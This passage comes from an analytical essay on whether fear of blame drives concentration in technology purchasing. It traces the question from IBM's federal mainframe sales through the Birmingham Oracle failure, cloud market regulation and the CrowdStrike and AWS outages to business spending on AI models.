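Federal customers were also less loyal to IBM. Among offices that had only IBM systems, 56 percent of purchases went to IBM again. The equivalent figures were 73 percent for Univac and 84 percent for Honeywell. In surveys of private firms, IBM kept about 90 percent of its customers, a higher share than any rival.

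Blame avoidance could explain why IBM sold poorly to federal agencies. The Brooks Act of 1965 gave the General Services Administration (GSA) power to supervise agencies' computer purchases. Many people believed that Jack Brooks, a congressman on the committee that oversaw the process, watched purchases from IBM especially closely. Greenstein quotes a dissertation by Paul Werling, which called it "common knowledge" that the committee would delay orders from IBM if it could. If they were right, choosing IBM was unusually hard for federal officials to defend while it was the easiest choice to defend in private business. IBM's poor federal sales would then suggest that buyers care a great deal about whether they can defend a purchase.

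Greenstein found a more mundane explanation than blame avoidance in the equipment that offices already had. The main sample contained 559 purchases by offices that had systems from one vendor or none. A multinomial logit model estimated how an office's existing equipment changed its odds of choosing each of the five largest mainframe vendors. The model controlled for the size of the new system, the kind of agency and whether the office wanted the system for a specialised task.

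Offices were much more likely to choose a vendor if they already had one of its systems, but the amount they had invested with the vendor made little difference. This would make sense if most of the cost of switching came from one-off tasks, such as retraining staff and setting up a new operating system.

IBM's advantage depended on which of its machines an office had. Its 1400 series, from the early 1960s, was not fully compatible with System/360 or the later 370. IBM supplied a program that let a 360 imitate a 1400, but government auditors recommended redesigning the old software instead. Offices that still had a 1400 made just over 40 percent of the purchases by offices with IBM systems.

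Greenstein's model gives estimates for an office whose newest system was three years old, leaving aside how much equipment it had. A system from one of IBM's rivals multiplied the odds of choosing that rival again by about 10 (e raised to the power 2.30). A 360 or 370 multiplied the odds of choosing IBM by about 9, but an earlier IBM model multiplied them by about 0.8, so it gave IBM no advantage.

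If officials had mainly wanted the protection from blame that IBM's name offered, the model of their old machine should have mattered much less. But if Brooks really had made IBM hard to defend in the federal government, that was an unlikely place to find this motive. The result is therefore weaker evidence about why private firms stayed with IBM than about why agencies left it.

Greenstein also warns that the data cannot fully separate switching costs from satisfaction with a vendor or from the effects of oversight. In one scenario that fits the results, agencies argued for their existing vendor only where they could show that switching would be expensive. An office with a 360 would then have had both an easier upgrade and a better excuse for buying from IBM. Even so, the published version, Greenstein (1993), attributed IBM's apparent disadvantage with agencies largely to incompatibilities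 in its own product line.

Even when switching costs are real, a government still has to decide whether to count them when it compares bids. Agencies complained in the late 1970s that the GSA ignored the cost of converting their software. In *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, Cabral and Greenstein (1989) explain that counting this cost helps avoid needless switches but also protects the existing vendor from competition.

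### How IBM stopped being the safe choice

IBM lost its position mainly because customers began to buy other kinds of computers. DEC was best known for minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. It supplied under 4 percent of the systems in Greenstein's purchase data from 1972 to 1979, but 25 percent from 1980 to 1983. In the later period, it sold agencies 183 systems, while IBM sold 157.

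Smaller machines probably reduced the fear of blame as well as the cost. A department could buy one from its own budget, and a failure was less likely to stop the whole organisation's payroll. Greenstein notes that low-value federal purchases could escape oversight altogether.

IBM's reputation helped it at first in personal computers. It launched the IBM PC in 1981, and businesses soon treated that machine as the standard. But IBM had obtained the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel, and both companies could sell to others. Compaq and other manufacturers soon made computers that ran the same software, so a manager could defend buying a cheaper machine by pointing out that it was compatible.

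As the market changed, people applied the saying to other vendors. A 1995 *Datamation* article in Popik's collection said that nobody ever got fired for buying Microsoft. In 1999 a contributor to an online forum listed IBM, Unix, Oracle and Microsoft's NT as successive safe choices. By then IBM had been through a crisis, losing about $8 billion in 1993.

If the saying does date from the mid-1960s, IBM was the industry's safe choice for roughly 25 years, long enough to shape a manager's whole career. Managers did not have to become braver for IBM's dominance to end, because many of them could treat Microsoft as the new safe choice. IBM is still the leading maker of mainframes, whose customers would have to move decades of software if they switched.

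### Who took the blame for Birmingham's Oracle system?

Large software vendors now have something like IBM's old reputation. If that reputation protects managers from blame, it should do so when a purchase goes badly wrong, as one did at Birmingham City Council in England.

In 2019 the council decided to replace its software from SAP, a large German company, with Oracle Fusion, a cloud package for accounts, payroll and personnel. It had used SAP since 1999, and SAP planned to stop supporting the old version. Computer Weekly's *Auditor* (2025) says the council switched on the advice of a consultancy, Socitm Advisory. The published reports do not say that officials privately preferred another product, so the purchase may not have been defensive, and the case is more useful as evidence about blame than about defensive buying.

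Birmingham City Council originally budgeted just under £20 million for its Oracle system. The system went live in April 2022, a year late, and left the council unable to produce accounts that could pass an audit. The council effectively declared itself bankrupt in 2023, although its auditor, Grant Thornton, called the software a contributory rather than a fundamental cause. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) reports that the council has spent £128.1 million on two attempts, and that the rebuilt system went live in August 2026.

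Grant Thornton's public report of February 2025 mostly blamed the council's management. Officials had customised the software when they were supposed to change the council's working practices to fit it, and had launched it before testing several core parts. "Nobody took ownership," the auditor Mark Stocks told councillors, according to Computer Weekly's *Why did IT suppliers allow Birmingham City Council to go live* (2025). Stocks also said all the suppliers had advised the council to go live. Grant Thornton put its findings on the suppliers in a separate report, which remains confidential because it is legally privileged.

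Other people spread the blame more widely. In Computer Weekly's *Who takes responsibility?*, councillors accuse senior officers of misleading them, and some ask why the auditor did not do more. *Birmingham council Oracle* reports that the council's leader accepted responsibility for its failings but also blamed the national government. An article in The Conversation argues that the council's emphasis on equal-pay claims as the reason for its bankruptcy shielded its senior executives from blame. James Brackley, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, said that Oracle had serious questions to answer, as did the council, the auditor and the previous government.

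Published criticism focuses far more on how the council installed Oracle than on why it chose Oracle. In its own notice on Find a Tender, a government website, the council attributes the faults to the customisation. If the council had bought from a start-up, critics might well have attacked its choice of supplier first. The focus on installation fits the model's assumption that a manager gets less blame when a dominant vendor fails, but one case without a comparison can't confirm it.

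Nobody seems to have reported that anyone lost their job over the project, though many senior officers left the council during those years. By November 2026, nobody had made public any legal claim against the suppliers or any payment from them.

The council also kept Oracle as its vendor. In February 2024 a councillor asked whether it was time to stop throwing good money after bad, and officials said they were still considering alternatives, according to *City council megaproject mulls ditching Oracle after budget balloons to £131M* (2024). The council then chose to rebuild the Oracle system. It gave Oracle a consulting contract worth almost £10 million to help with the rebuild, and Contracts Finder (2024) lists a further two-year licence contract worth £1.3 million.

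Officials who feared blame would have had a reason to stay with Oracle, because leaving would have meant admitting the original choice was wrong. But staying may also have been prudent. If customisation had caused most of the faults, a standard version of the same product could fix them, whereas switching products would have required another long, risky installation.

Some customers do leave large vendors, as the supermarket chain Lidl did in 2018 when it abandoned a new SAP system after spending seven years and $500 million on it, according to Computer Weekly's *Should you get fired for buying IBM?*, an opinion piece by a venture capitalist who invests in challengers. The article also cites the UK Post Office, which got its accounting system from Fujitsu, a large Japanese technology company. Hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran local branches and had not chosen Fujitsu, were convicted of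 theft, fraud and false accounting because of faulty data in that system.

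## Did blame avoidance help to concentrate cloud computing?

The safe choice in computing changed again when organisations began to rent storage and processing from cloud providers. Amazon began offering both in 2006 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), when people knew the company mainly as a bookseller. Organisations normally kept their own servers, and a manager who sent patient records to Amazon and lost them would have struggled to explain why they weren't kept in-house. Fear of blame probably held back the whole cloud market at first, and AWS could benefit from that fear only once managers could defend choosing it.

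In 2011 the US government told federal agencies to consider cloud services before making new technology investments, so officials who kept buying servers had to justify that choice. In 2013 the CIA gave AWS a contract worth up to $600 million, although IBM had offered a lower price. IBM protested, but a federal judge upheld the award. Other buyers could then point out that the CIA trusted AWS with its data. The CIA's decision looks like the opposite of defensive procurement, since it rejected a bidder that was both cheaper and the most famous name in computing.

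The move to the cloud is only partly complete. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that 36 percent of computing workloads ran in the cloud in 2025, and the same share ran on organisations' own premises.

### Market shares since 2015

Around 2015, Mission Critical Magazine's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases* listed Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google as the four leaders in cloud services, with well over half of worldwide revenue between them. Amazon had roughly 30 percent and Microsoft roughly 10 percent. These estimates came from Synergy Research Group, as do the later ones in the table. The table's 2021 figures are from DC Post MEA's *Cloud market grows by 37% worldwide*, and the others are from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) and Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market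 Share Trends* (2025).

| Third quarter of | Worldwide spending | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | The three firms' contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $45 billion | 33% | 20% | 10% | 1,589 |
| 2025 | $107 billion | 29% | 20% | 13% | 1,410 |
| 2026 | $168 billion | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293 |

The three firms' combined share has stayed a little over 60 percent throughout, but the split between them has become more even. This is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for a single safe vendor. In the tipping model, a leader becomes safer to choose as its share grows, but Amazon's share has fallen by seven percentage points in five years. The figures are more consistent with managers regarding all three firms as respectable and choosing among them for other reasons, though they would also be consistent with blame making no difference.

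IBM's record also counts against the idea that a name buyers can defend is enough to win the market. IBM entered the cloud business with the industry's strongest reputation as a safe choice, but lost to Amazon, which began as a bookseller. Haranas puts IBM among the companies with about 1 percent of the market in 2026.

Worldwide market shares are a rough guide to what ordinary organisations buy, because they measure spending, and an AI developer that rents a whole data centre can outspend thousands of hospitals. Microsoft's share may also not be comparable over time, because Synergy Research Group has changed how it treats revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to a footnote in its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*.

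### The UK investigation

The best evidence on why cloud customers stay with their providers comes from *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The investigation found that UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Across the UK and the European Economic Area, Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic infrastructure, such as storage and processing, and Google had 5 to 10 percent. Even the lowest figures in those ranges put the HHI just above 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The market for platforms on which customers build and run applications was less concentrated, with Microsoft holding 20 to 30 percent and Amazon 10 to 20 percent.

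Less than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. If 1 percent left each year, about 90 percent would still be with their first provider after ten years. Using more than one provider was more common than switching, especially among large customers, but even they generally spent most of their money with one provider.

The CMA identified several causes:

- Data centres and networks cost a great deal to build, and a company that leaves the market can recover little of the money. Large providers also have lower average costs and a wider range of services, which customers value.
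- Providers charged egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. These discouraged both switching and multi-homing, particularly for small customers and those with a lot of stored data.
- Each cloud has its own features and interfaces. Customers who move must rework their software, and their staff may lack the skills to run it on the new system.
- Microsoft's licences made its software dearer or less useful on rival clouds. Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for a product than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers for it.

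The CMA also found that discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending did not harm competition in their current form, and neither did free credits for new customers.

### How much is left for blame avoidance to explain?

The CMA's list does not include fear of blame. This omission is weak evidence that fear of blame did not contribute to concentration, because a competition authority looks mostly for things it can order sellers to change, and it has no power over how a hospital board assigns blame.

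Egress fees and technical barriers explain why customers stay with Amazon or Microsoft, but not why they first chose them. Economies of scale and a wide range of services partly explain that choice, and Microsoft's licences explain some of Microsoft's success. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, examined the market before the CMA did, and its *Cloud services market study final report* found that providers compete mainly for customers who are first moving to the cloud. Blame avoidance could therefore have the most influence on that first choice. These fees and barriers can then keep a customer with a provider chosen to avoid blame for years after the manager who chose it has left.

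There is little direct evidence about the first decision. In the CMA's *Appendix B*, on how customers choose, one provider said brand trust was an important factor. But trusting a brand can be prudent rather than a way to avoid blame, and providers are not the best source on their customers' motives.

The CMA described Microsoft's and Amazon's lead in the public sector as consistent with their position in the market overall. Officials should be more inclined than private managers to pick the biggest names, because auditors, elected politicians and newspapers all watch what public bodies buy. If officials were much more defensive than private managers, one would expect the lead to be larger in the public sector. The comparison is crude, because public bodies must normally put contracts out to tender, which could offset the effect, and because private managers fear blame too. Tech Policy Press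 reports that some smaller providers thought contracts had not gone fairly to tender and that the largest providers had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants.

On this evidence, most of the concentration would probably exist without blame avoidance. Fear of blame may have added to the leaders' share of first-time customers, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Making it cheaper to leave

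The CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose rules on how each behaves. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to investigate for the time being and accepted voluntary changes instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists these changes. Both firms agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers who switch, even if they move only one service, and to give them at least 180 days to switch. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and Amazon 90. Both also agreed to charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses together, and to link their data centres to each other's and to Google's.

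The board saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences, and in May it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that market. Woollacott reports in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (2026) that the CMA attributes Microsoft's strength there to barriers to switching, including its commercial practices and how well its products work together. Microsoft disputes this and says its products are open. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

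The CMA reported on the cloud changes the same day. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*, says AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wants customers to be able to manage logins and move systems across clouds more easily, and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. In November it asked developers for evidence about both problems (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

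If egress fees were a major reason customers stayed with their provider, switching should rise noticeably above 1 percent now that the fees are gone. If it doesn't, the remaining explanations are technical barriers, satisfaction with the provider and fear of blame. AI coding agents may help to separate these explanations, because the CMA expects them to reduce the engineering work of moving. No new switching rate seems to be available yet, and the CMA plans its next update for spring 2027.

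### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

How customers respond to failures is a more direct test of the claim. If managers get little blame for a shared failure, customers should stay with a well-known vendor even after it fails badly.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a routine update describing new attack patterns. The update called for 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it read outside the memory set aside for the inputs, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's own checks had missed the error, and it had sent the update to everyone at once instead of trying it on a few customers first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and technicians had to repair them by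 hand.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1 percent of the total, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of that.

Very few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. The company reported keeping about 97 percent of its subscription revenue, roughly half a percentage point less than before. That figure counts only the revenue lost when customers leave altogether, so it misses cuts by those who stayed but bought less. It also includes customers who were in the middle of a contract. If only a third of revenue came up for renewal in a year, a 3 percent loss overall would be 9 percent of the revenue that could have gone elsewhere, and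 the outage would account for only about 1.5 of those 9 percentage points.

The outage hurt new business more. In the quarter from August to October 2024, CrowdStrike added $153 million in annual subscription revenue, 31 percent less than in the same quarter of 2023. Part of the drop came because the company made amends by giving customers products it would otherwise have sold them. A year later the figure was $265 million, well above its level before the outage.

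A company can still be blamed for a failure it shares with others, as Delta Air Lines was after the CrowdStrike outage. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million, while other US airlines affected by the outage recovered much sooner. The US Department of Transportation opened an investigation into Delta, and Microsoft suggested that the airline's old systems were to blame. Zwiebel's model of managers' reputations would predict this blame, because the excuse of shared bad luck protects only those who do no worse than their peers. Delta sued CrowdStrike, and in 2025 a judge let most of the case go ahead. CrowdStrike argues that its contract limits any payment to a few million dollars.

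### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The AWS outage began late on 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, in Northern Virginia, home to Amazon's oldest and busiest group of data centres. Many of Amazon's services there rely on a database called DynamoDB. Software finds the database by looking up its address in a directory, which automated programs keep up to date. One of these programs ran late and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another program, which was clearing away old sets, then deleted the one that had just been written. This left the directory entry empty, so software could no longer find the database.

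Engineers restored the database's address within three hours. By then the fault had spread to the system that starts new virtual servers, and it later reached the system that distributes internet traffic among them, so full recovery took about 15 hours. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received more than 17 million reports covering about 3,500 companies. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, Lloyds Bank and the UK tax authority all had problems. Parametrix estimated that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million, and the risk analysts CyberCube estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million.

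There is no public count of customers who left. Haranas reports that AWS revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46 billion, 39 percent more than a year earlier, which rules out a mass departure but not a small one. Amazon did lose three percentage points of market share over the same year, a faster decline than before. But Google's cloud revenue doubled in that period, and demand for AI is a more likely reason for both changes than a 15-hour outage.

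Staying with Amazon was also a reasonable decision. Nine days after Amazon's outage, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure for about eight hours, so a customer who had switched immediately would have had two outages in a fortnight. Customers who wanted more protection could spread their systems over several of Amazon's regions, which is usually cheaper than leaving. Public criticism was mostly directed at Amazon and, in Britain, at the government, when members of Parliament asked why the Treasury had not yet put the company under direct financial oversight. Few people seem to have asked why any particular bank had chosen AWS.

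### Microsoft's security and the US government

In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, published a report accusing Microsoft, one of the government's largest suppliers, of carelessness. The board had examined how hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023. The hackers read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They got in with a digital key from 2016 that Microsoft should have retired years earlier. Microsoft did not know how they had obtained it. The State Department noticed the intrusion only because it paid for a more expensive licence that included detailed activity logs.

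The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", but federal agencies kept buying from Microsoft.

Within weeks of the report, the Defense Department was considering a plan to move the whole department to Microsoft's top licence, and two senators wrote to object that this would deepen the department's dependence on the company. In September 2025 the General Services Administration announced a government-wide discount agreement covering Microsoft's office software, cloud and security products. It expected agencies to save $3.1 billion in the first year. State Department officials, however, reportedly told Senate staff in 2023 that they were moving to a mix of vendors.

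Officials may have expected Microsoft to take the blame for any further failure, as it had for the last one. The board criticized the company more sharply than the agencies that had chosen it. But agencies also had a simpler reason to buy from Microsoft. Millions of federal employees already used its software, and the quickest way to get better logs and security tools was to buy a higher tier of it. *ProPublica* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had offered agencies free security upgrades starting in 2021, and that many began paying once the free period ended because replacing the products would have been costly and disruptive.

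### Why did so few customers leave?

Customers may stay with a provider after a failure because managers expect little blame for a failure they shared with others, or because leaving would cost too much. The cost of leaving explains the Amazon case well enough on its own. Fewer than 1 percent of UK cloud customers switched providers in ordinary years, so there was no reason to expect many to leave after one outage, whether or not their boards blamed managers for it.

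Lock-in is a weaker explanation for CrowdStrike's retention. Replacing its software means removing one program from every machine and installing another, which is tedious in a large organisation but much easier than rebuilding applications for a new cloud. Rivals also offered its customers discounts, yet retention was still about 97 percent. Blame avoidance may explain more here, but customers may also have stayed because they thought CrowdStrike caught hackers better than its rivals did and would be more careful in future.

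New customers are more informative than existing ones, because they have no CrowdStrike product to switch away from. New sales should have held up if buyers thought a famous vendor's failure would be easy to excuse, and should have fallen and stayed down if only switching costs kept customers loyal. CrowdStrike's new sales fell sharply, then recovered within about a year, which doesn't fully fit either account. Buyers may have become cautious for a while and then decided the company had fixed the problem, or they may have waited until the outage was no longer the first thing a board would ask about.

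A better test would compare a well-known vendor with an obscure one after failures of similar size, where customers of both faced similar switching costs. If the obscure vendor lost a much larger share of its customers, switching costs could not explain the difference. Researchers would still have to allow for the fact that customers may learn more from a failure when the vendor has a short record. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, perhaps because an obscure vendor's outage rarely gets enough attention for anyone to count how many customers left.

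## How concentrated is business use of AI, and is blame avoidance the cause?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive most of what businesses spend on AI models, and the market has become much more concentrated in the past year. But Anthropic, which receives the largest share, was a two-year-old start-up in 2023, so fear of blame is unlikely to explain why it leads. It may help explain which few companies buyers consider.

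### Shares of spending

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's annual report on enterprise AI, puts Anthropic at 55 percent of business spending on models through APIs, OpenAI at 31 percent and Google at 9 percent. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent. These figures give the following Herfindahl-Hirschman indexes:

- 2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770
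- 2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

Other vendors have 5 percent of the market between them, which would add only 25 points to the 2026 total even if one company had all of it. The index is more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The report draws on a September 2026 survey of about 400 US decision-makers who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it benefits if Anthropic looks strong.

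API spending is also only part of business spending on AI, because many organisations get AI through software they already have. Menlo Ventures (2025) excluded these built-in features, and models that cloud companies host for their customers, from its previous estimate of the whole market. If the 2026 figures have the same omissions, they leave out many of the purchases in which a nervous manager would be most likely to stay with a familiar supplier.

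### Other measures, other leaders

Other data put different companies first. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, estimated that OpenAI had about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models in January 2026. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, so two investors have now each estimated that a company they backed has a little over half the market.

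The two surveys' results could also differ for reasons other than bias. The January survey came eight months before Menlo's and covered executives at 100 very large companies in several countries. It also left out start-ups that make AI coding tools, and including them would probably have raised Anthropic's share.

Some sources count customers instead of money. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives October figures from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills and can see which of its customers pay each AI vendor. The technology news site VentureBeat asked organisations which platform they mainly use to coordinate AI agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked financial firms whose models they use (*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 2026).

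| Source | Who it covers | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | About 400 US decision-makers | Share of API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 executives at very large companies | Share of spending on models | not given | 56% | not given |
| Kharazian | US businesses that use Ramp | Businesses that pay the vendor | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
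| Marshall | 162 organisations with at least 100 staff | Main platform for AI agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 financial firms | Firms that use the vendor's models | 35% | 76% | 57% |

The Ramp and Cambridge percentages count a firm once for every vendor it uses, so they show how widely a vendor's products have spread. They are not market shares and can't be used to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index. In the VentureBeat survey, each organisation named one main platform, and the three companies in the table contribute a little under 1,800 points to the index, less than half the figure from Menlo's data.

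Each source also misses some buyers. Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 US organisations, but Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, notes that many are technology firms and that large corporations with other expense systems are absent. Large organisations also often buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and their bills may not show who developed the model.

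VentureBeat's sample is small, and the leading company keeps changing. Microsoft came first in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. As Marshall points out, the sample changed too, so the August result doesn't show a trend.

A few very heavy users probably explain much of the mismatch between spending and customer counts. According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, compared with a median of $10,200 among the top 1 percent.

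Shares of spending therefore mostly reflect the choices of a few enthusiastic technology companies. They are weak evidence of what a typical hospital or council buys, which is where blame avoidance seems most plausible. Even if every hospital in a country bought defensively, Menlo's figures might not change noticeably.

### Banks and insurers

The Cambridge survey covered 203 fintechs (young technology-based financial firms) and 149 traditional financial institutions, as well as AI vendors and regulators. OpenAI was the most widely used developer, but the typical firm did not rely on it alone, although one might expect financial firms to buy defensively because they answer to strict regulators. The shares of firms using each of four developers, including 15 percent for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, sum to 183 percent, so firms used an average of at least 1.8 developers each.

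In the survey summarized in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the top three cloud providers served more than 80 percent of the financial firms. Concentration worried 43 percent of the regulators but only 28 percent of the firms.

British data show similar concentration among cloud hosts. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority received survey responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2026). The three largest providers had 79 percent of the reported cloud and computing relationships, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

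In the 2024 survey, the top three providers accounted for 73 percent of reported cloud providers and 44 percent of reported model providers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). These percentages are based on the number of relationships, so a bank's small trial of a model counts as much as the system it uses every day.

British financial firms also buy more of their most important AI from outside suppliers than they used to. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35 percent in 2024. The comparison is rough, because different firms answered in the two years and the share of systems they rated highly material fell from 16 percent to 7 percent.

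Only 24 percent of surveyed firms reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77 percent for their own, and 81 percent relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. A bank that can't examine a model has to judge the company behind it, which favors well-known vendors. Relying on a vendor's name may be prudent or defensive, and the survey figures don't show which.

### The case against blame avoidance

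Menlo's estimates show Anthropic, a start-up, overtaking OpenAI and pulling far ahead of Google. Buyers who mainly wanted protection from blame would have had good reason to stay with OpenAI, which had half the market in 2023 and the most famous product, or to choose Google, one of the best-known companies in the world. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from a passage quoted by Willison (2024), and the mid-2025 figures come from the National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

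| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | not given |
| 2024 | 24% | 34% | not given |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |

Menlo has described what it measures in slightly different ways over the years, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact figures.

Few customers had to leave a vendor for market shares to shift this much, because the market was growing so fast that new spending mattered far more than old. In the mid-2025 survey, only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the previous year. Menlo estimates that total business spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's sales would have more than doubled despite its share falling by more than half, and Anthropic would have won about 58 percent of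 the added spending.

More than four-fifths of the spending is new, so switching costs can't explain most of the current shares. In cloud computing, blame avoidance seemed most likely to influence a customer's first choice of provider, before leaving became expensive. In AI, much of the market has been making new choices, and most of the money went to a challenger.

This is weaker evidence about the latest year than about the earlier ones, because Anthropic may have become a safe choice itself once it had taken the lead. The tipping model would predict a rise like the one from 40 to 55 percent if each purchase made the next one easier to defend, but a better product could produce the same rise.

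When Menlo asked buyers in mid-2025 why they had switched, 61 percent cited performance, 36 percent price, and 22 percent security and compliance, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*. The survey covered 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large enterprises, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025). In 2024 the answers were more even, with 46 percent citing security and safety, 44 percent price, and 42 percent performance. These surveys probably understate blame avoidance, because buyers who acted out of fear could cite performance as a more respectable reason.

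Business purchases are better evidence that capability matters. Coding tools account for $34.0 billion of the $77.3 billion that Menlo estimates businesses spend on AI applications, and companies founded around AI have 96 percent of the coding market. Programmers can often see within minutes whether a tool's code works, so a manager who picks an unfamiliar product can quickly show that it was a good choice. Bellé and colleagues' experiments with Italian officials fit this explanation, since pressure to conform no longer swayed the officials when they had to compare performance figures themselves.

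The Pentagon dispute is another test, because from February 2026 it made Anthropic a harder choice to defend while Anthropic's models stayed the same. If business buyers had mainly feared blame, the share paying Anthropic should have fallen. Yet by May, 41 percent of Ramp's customers were paying Anthropic and 39 percent were paying OpenAI, according to Kitson, and by October Anthropic's figure had reached 44.8 percent.

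That evidence is strongest for the kind of firm Ramp serves. Many of its customers are technology companies, which may do little business with the federal government and may have sympathised with Anthropic. Managers at defence contractors could have behaved very differently without changing the total much.

Many buyers also spread their risk by using more than one vendor. Wang and colleagues found that 81 percent of large companies were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. In Ramp's October data, 56.8 percent of businesses paid for some AI, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic, and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. At least 28.6 percent therefore paid both, or about half of those that paid for any AI. But many of the extra contracts may be small. OpenAI still had more than half of the spending in Wang and colleagues' survey, and a small second contract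 does little to stop a market from tipping toward one company.

### The case for it

The best evidence that buyers like familiar suppliers is that 65% of the executives in the same survey preferred products from established companies when these were available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. Microsoft's Copilot products led in both workplace chat and coding among the surveyed companies, a very different result from Menlo's.

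Executives could cite trust and simpler procurement to hide a wish to avoid blame, but both can also be prudent reasons for choosing an established product. A decision is defensive only if the executive thinks the established product is worse, and the survey did not establish that the executives thought so. Some may not have known whether it was. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which software developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft Copilot fell by 48 points after they tried a rival, Cursor. A company whose developers have never tried Cursor may keep Copilot without making a defensive decision.

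According to Menlo, established software firms also receive 91 percent of AI spending in IT and 68 percent in human resources (HR), and both shares have grown since 2025. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) credits the whole IT share to ServiceNow and the whole HR share to Workday, but Menlo's own summary credits both shares to established firms in general.

Ease of integration could explain this even if fear of blame plays no part. An assistant that answers questions about holiday entitlement needs access to staff records, and the company that already stores those records can provide that access most easily.

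Spending on customer service and sales suggests that neither explanation is complete. Menlo found little evidence that businesses were replacing their old systems for customer records, so the established suppliers should have a similar advantage there. Mistakes in front of customers are also more embarrassing than mistakes in an internal IT request, as Air Canada found. Yet SaaStr lists start-ups as the winners in both customer service and sales. IT and HR together also account for only $2.5 billion, about 3 percent of spending on AI applications.

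Menlo finds that open models, which anyone can download and run, have 19 percent of business usage but only 4 percent of spending. Usage is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that vendors charge for. These figures at first seem to be better evidence of blame avoidance.

Price accounts for the whole gap. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's survey. If businesses used 100 million tokens, 19 million of them on open models, the bill would be:

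- open models: 19 × $0.13 = $2.47
- closed models: 81 × $0.70 = $56.70

Open models would then receive 4 percent of the money, just as Menlo found.

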